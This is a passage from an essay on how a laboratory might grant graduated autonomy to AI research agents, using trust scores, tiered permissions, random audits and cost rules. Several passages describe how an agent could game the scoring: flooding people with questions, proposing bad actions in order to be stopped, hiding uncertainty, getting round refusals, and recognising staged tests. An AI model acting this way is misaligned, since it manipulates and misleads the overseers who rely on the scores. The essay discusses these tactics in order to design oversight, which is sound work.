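Sato considers some forms of manipulation, such as an agent flooding people with trivial questions. The agent's judgement score goes down slightly if a person approves a request in under 30 seconds. But the agent could avoid this penalty by writing a question that takes a minute to read. It gets the most credit when the person stops the action altogether, so its best move is to propose something terrible and then politely ask about it. It can also avoid the penalty for asking too little by never declaring that it is uncertain.

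Precision is the worst fit for research. Its formula is

score = 1 − min(1, reversal rate / 0.05)

An agent that undoes 2 of every 100 actions scores 0.6, and one that undoes 5 scores zero. (The draft's example gives an agent with one reversal in 47 actions a score of 0.90, but the formula gives 0.57.) People can exempt reversals with an outside cause, such as a failed server, but an agent still loses points if it finds a bug in its own analysis and reruns everything, which is what the laboratory wants agents to do.

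Agents could learn bad habits from two other details. An agent gets one of the system's strongest penalties if it asks for urgent help and no one answers in time, which would discourage the laboratory's agent from asking anything at night. An agent also gains more by getting round a refusal than by accepting it, because stopping counts as neutral. After the security incidents of summer 2026, a laboratory might prefer to reward accepting a refusal more than getting round it.

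Gaming the scores requires an operator who writes instructions with them in mind or a developer who trains on them. An agent exposed to neither may produce ungamed scores. Even those would reveal little about the quality of its research, because the access rules can't test whether a conclusion is true. An agent could reach a wrong conclusion while being confident, finishing every session and reversing nothing.

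### Decay and human approval in the draft

Scores move back towards the starting value of 0.5 when an agent is idle. For a score *s* and a half-life of *H* days, the simplest version that fits the draft is

score after *t* days = 0.5 + (*s* − 0.5) × 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Judgement has a half-life of 45 days, so a score of 0.88 falls to 0.69 after 45 idle days. This rule makes sense for people, whose skills fade, but a model's weights don't change while the agent is idle. An agent's record goes out of date when its version, tools or work change, which can happen even if the agent is busy every day.

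To qualify for more authority, an agent needs 20 sessions behind each of its five scores, all five scores above the operator's thresholds and none declining, and no very negative event in the past 30 days. A human must then approve the change, and operators can't turn that requirement off. In the draft's example, an agent is proposed for the highest level of authority after reaching its goal in 26 of 30 sessions. Its long-run success rate could be from about 70% to 95%, so the person who approves the change needs to know that 30 sessions give only a rough estimate.

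Human approval also covers less than it appears to, because operators can write rules that grant access based on the scores. For example, a rule could let an agent read health data once two of its scores are high enough. The agent's original permission has to allow for this, but nobody approves the new access when it begins.

Reductions in autonomy, by contrast, can happen too slowly. Operators are allowed to automate only the mildest ones, and a person must approve any reduction that follows a serious event. If the laboratory's agent committed a serious violation at three in the morning, it would keep its authority until someone woke up and approved the reduction.

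### Four tiers at AWS

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, makes demotion immediate. AWS sells the products that run each part of this scheme and gives no results from using it. The design is still worth comparing with others because it is more specific than most.

Each agent has a score from 0 to 100, based on the accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency of its last 50 actions. Whatever its test results, every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, where it can only read and list. In the second tier it can also write, but risky actions need human approval. In the third it can run and modify things while the system flags anomalies. In the fourth, which requires a score above 90, it has full access and people review its work only afterwards.

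Several rules keep the score from misleading people. Safety has its own minimum because it is only 20% of the total. Otherwise, an agent with no safety points and full marks for everything else would score 80 and reach the third tier. The safety score is also limited by the share of proposed actions that people reject, so if they reject 30%, it can't exceed 70. To keep an agent from moving back and forth between two tiers, it has to score five points above the bottom of a tier to enter it but drops out only at the bottom.

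Any change to an agent's instructions, configuration or tools triggers a new round of tests, and a single unauthorised action in the hostile tests blocks the release. These rules are stricter than anything in Sato's draft, which has no rule for a new model under an old name. They could still miss an unannounced change by the model's provider.

The weak point is the 50 actions, which a research agent can take in a few minutes. AWS requires the score to stay high for a whole window, so reaching the top might take about 100 actions. An agent that does something dangerous once in 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 without doing so. It would then have full access, and AWS's description doesn't include human approval of the promotion. The laboratory would do better to combine AWS's fast demotions with Sato's human approval for increases.

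### Trainee doctors and new drivers

Medicine has long combined tests with supervised practice. Since 2005, many training programmes have divided clinical work into "entrustable professional activities", tasks that a supervisor can hand to a trainee who is ready. For each activity, the trainee starts with permission only to observe and moves through levels of supervision. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* compares the formal entrustment decision to a licence for one activity, which a team typically grants based on many observations. Such a licence is close to what the laboratory needs, since it could let an agent rerun experiments alone without letting it draw conclusions alone.

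Supervisors also make informal decisions every day, and these are less reassuring. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* notes that such decisions are often implicit and depend on how busy the service is. Supervisors can also differ in their gut feelings about similar trainees. Researchers with a deadline will feel the same pressure to let the agent proceed.

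Evidence that the system works is thinner than its popularity suggests. Training programmes for children's specialists in the United States link each activity to ratings of narrower skills. Experts drew up those links, and data to support them are lacking, according to *Relationship between epa level of supervision with their associated subcompetency milestone levels*. Supervisors' ratings of such skills also failed to predict deaths among the patients of newly trained hospital doctors, while examination scores did predict them. Neither finding shows that staged responsibility is a bad idea, but a hospital that dropped the examination and relied on supervisors' impressions would be taking a real risk.

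Graduated driver licensing has better outcome data. A new driver typically passes a written test, practises with an adult for several months, passes a road test, and then drives alone with limits on night driving and young passengers before gaining full rights. *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers* (Masten, Foss and Marshall, 2011) compared US states over about two decades. Strong programmes, with limits on both night driving and passengers, were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds.

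Perhaps some teenagers waited until 18 to avoid the restrictions and then had less practice, though the study can't establish that. Restrictions seem to prevent harm mostly by keeping beginners out of dangerous situations, and some of the harm may come back when the restrictions end.

Both comparisons are limited because trainees and young drivers improve during the supervised months, while an agent with fixed weights usually doesn't unless someone changes its instructions or gives it a memory. During probation, the laboratory learns only how good the agent already was, and once it knows that, it has no reason to extend the probation.

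### Why some work still needs random checks

If the head stops all review of routine tasks, the record for those tasks will stay at 2 errors in 200 unless a colleague happens to find another error. A month with no reported errors could then mean that the agent worked well or that nobody checked its work.

Suppose the developer updates the model without telling the laboratory, and the error rate on routine tasks rises from 1% to 10%. At 100 tasks a month, the laboratory now gets about 10 errors a month, costing $20,000. Randomly checking one task in ten costs $400 a month. Each check has a 7% chance of catching an error (10% × 70%), so the chance of catching at least one is 52% after a month and 89% after three months, which is slow given what the errors cost. If the laboratory knows about an update, it should check many more tasks just afterwards. Checking half of all tasks raises the chance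 of catching an error in the first month to 97%.

After the agent finishes its tasks, someone has to choose at random which ones to check. A reviewer who picks odd-looking reports will find more errors, which is useful, but those errors can't go into the estimate of the failure rate as if they came from a random sample. The laboratory can check a greater share of the larger tasks, as long as it weights the results to account for this. If it checks 10 of 20 larger tasks and finds one error, it should estimate about two errors among those 20. If it also checks 4 of 80 smaller tasks and finds none, the best estimate for all 100 tasks is still two errors, though it is rough because so few tasks were checked.

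AWS uses staged cases for the same purpose, mixing a few invented requests into an agent's normal traffic and comparing the agent's actions with the correct ones. An agent may recognise these cases, as it may recognise staged tests before deployment. Random checks of real work avoid this problem because the tasks are real and the laboratory selects them only after they end, so the agent knows only that a check is possible. The laboratory also needs staged cases for rare situations, since ten random checks a month will almost never include one that arises once in 1,000 tasks.

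### How supervision changes with experience

Most people who use agents don't follow a written rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how users of Claude Code adjust. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

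Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and argues against laws requiring approval of every action. The interruptions are some evidence that these users are still paying attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures less favorably, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase was four percentage points, which is consistent with either description. Only about a third of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

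The study also can't show that the extra freedom was deserved. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it, leaving more trusting people among the experienced users. New users start with manual approval switched on, so part of the change may just be people learning that they can switch it off. Almost all of these sessions were programming, where a test often shows within seconds whether the work is right. In much of research, checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, and Anthropic itself expects the shift to be slower in such fields.

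On Anthropic's developer interface, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, so people supervise harder work less closely. A laboratory that lets habit determine how closely it supervises its agents may well follow the same pattern.

Scientists want to know how an agent did its work as well as how often it is wrong. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reports interviews that Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, held with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Five concerns came up across the interviews, which Ai2 calls validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The scientists were happy to hand over large datasets, code and paperwork to agents. They also wanted ways to find out which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed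 the method they asked for, and which files it had opened.

Seventeen people from an existing network of contacts can't show what scientists in general think, but their concerns reveal a gap in the review rule, which uses only one number for loss. If an agent read confidential patient files and then got the right answer, the laboratory's grades would record no error. The head should treat some conduct as a serious failure whatever the result.

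One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach later. The laboratory also has a practical reason to preserve its researchers' skills. If they stop doing routine analyses, they may get worse at spotting mistakes in them and catch a smaller share without anyone noticing.

### A ceiling, a level and a reset

The laboratory can combine these rules by setting a ceiling on the agent's autonomy for each kind of task, based on possible harm and test results. The agent's track record then determines how close to that ceiling it can work. The laboratory lowers the agent's autonomy again after a serious failure or a change of version.

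| Kind of task | Loss from an unnoticed error | Lightest checking a record can earn |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reruns of standard experiments | $2,000 | A random check of one in ten |
| New analyses that colleagues will use | $20,000 | One review of every report |
| Results that set a project's direction | $200,000 | Two reviews of every report, one of which repeats the analysis |
| Deleting data, using administrator passwords, publishing | May be impossible to undo | A person approves each action beforehand |

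The ceilings on autonomy depend on how much an error costs. At $20,000 per error, the laboratory would need about 1,050 tasks without an error to be confident that skipping review is worthwhile, but the agent does only about 300 before its developer replaces it. At $200,000 per error, even a second review is worth its cost. If the agent errs 1% of the time and the first reviewer misses 30% of those errors, a second reviewer who catches 70% of the missed errors prevents an average of about $420 in losses per report.

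The last row doesn't depend on the error rate. Tomašev and colleagues also want tighter limits on irreversible actions. A clean record on low-stakes tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave with an administrator password.

Test results can only lower the limit on an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails the 50 problems gets no unsupervised work of that kind, and an agent that uses a planted password in a staged test gets no real passwords. A perfect score doesn't move a task up a row, because it doesn't reduce the harm a mistake would do.

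Below the ceiling, the agent starts with full review. For routine tasks, the head can use the average estimate, which falls below 2% after about 50 clean tasks. A person must approve each move to lighter checking, but moves to tighter checking are automatic. If a random check finds an ordinary serious error, full review resumes until the estimate is below the threshold again. If the agent conceals something, invents results or uses forbidden files, it returns to the lowest level of autonomy for every kind of task, and no number of earlier successes should offset this.

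When the agent's version changes, the laboratory reruns its tests and starts full review again, giving the old record little or no weight. It can also repeat a few old tasks each week to check for unannounced changes, although so few tasks will reveal only large ones.

Suppose an agent has a true error rate of 1% on routine work and does 300 such tasks in the 13 weeks before a new version replaces it. Each unreviewed task saves $40 and adds $14 in expected losses, a gain of $26. If the agent qualifies after 50 tasks, about 225 of the rest go unreviewed, and the laboratory gains about $5,850. Full review of all 300 would cost $12,000. A more cautious laboratory head, who waited for the 95% upper bound, would typically need about 240 tasks and gain only about $1,400, because few tasks would remain before the next version.

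Nobody has tried this combination on research agents. The dollar figures are invented, and the loss from a wrong result is hard to estimate even afterwards. A head who is unsure whether an error would cost $2,000 or $20,000 should use the higher row and see whether the cost of review is acceptable.

### Cost and delay

Reviewing every task may take too much time. At an hour per review, 100 tasks a month take up well over half of one person's working time, and an agent that doubled its output would need more than one full-time reviewer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* is about this bottleneck. In it, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva expects scientists to begin the day by reviewing what their agents ran overnight. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar problem with approving every command once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic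 has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, but the arithmetic supports it.

Delay has a price as well. If waiting for a review costs the laboratory *D*, the rule becomes

*p* × *d* × *L* < *R* + *D*

If delay costs $100 per task, the failure rate allowed for routine work without review rises from 2.9% to 10%, so an agent that fails one time in twelve would qualify. Counting the cost of delay is legitimate when a cluster of expensive machines is idle, but it is easy to abuse because an impatient manager can put any figure on a day's wait.

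The laboratory can often keep the review without the delay. If a step is easy to undo, the agent can continue while someone checks it, and the laboratory discards the later work if the check fails. Programs can also do part of the review, for example by tracing each reported number to a result file. Human reviewers will then find fewer errors per hour because the program has already caught the easy ones, so the laboratory should lower its estimate of *d*. Neither method helps with a deleted dataset or a published mistake.

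The harder objection is that the laboratory bears the whole cost of a review, while another group may lose a year to a false result the laboratory publishes. If the head counts only the laboratory's own losses, the rule will lead to too little checking, even if the other numbers have been measured carefully. A funder or a journal could correct this by requiring review of work that others will rely on, and would then have to decide whether to help pay for it.
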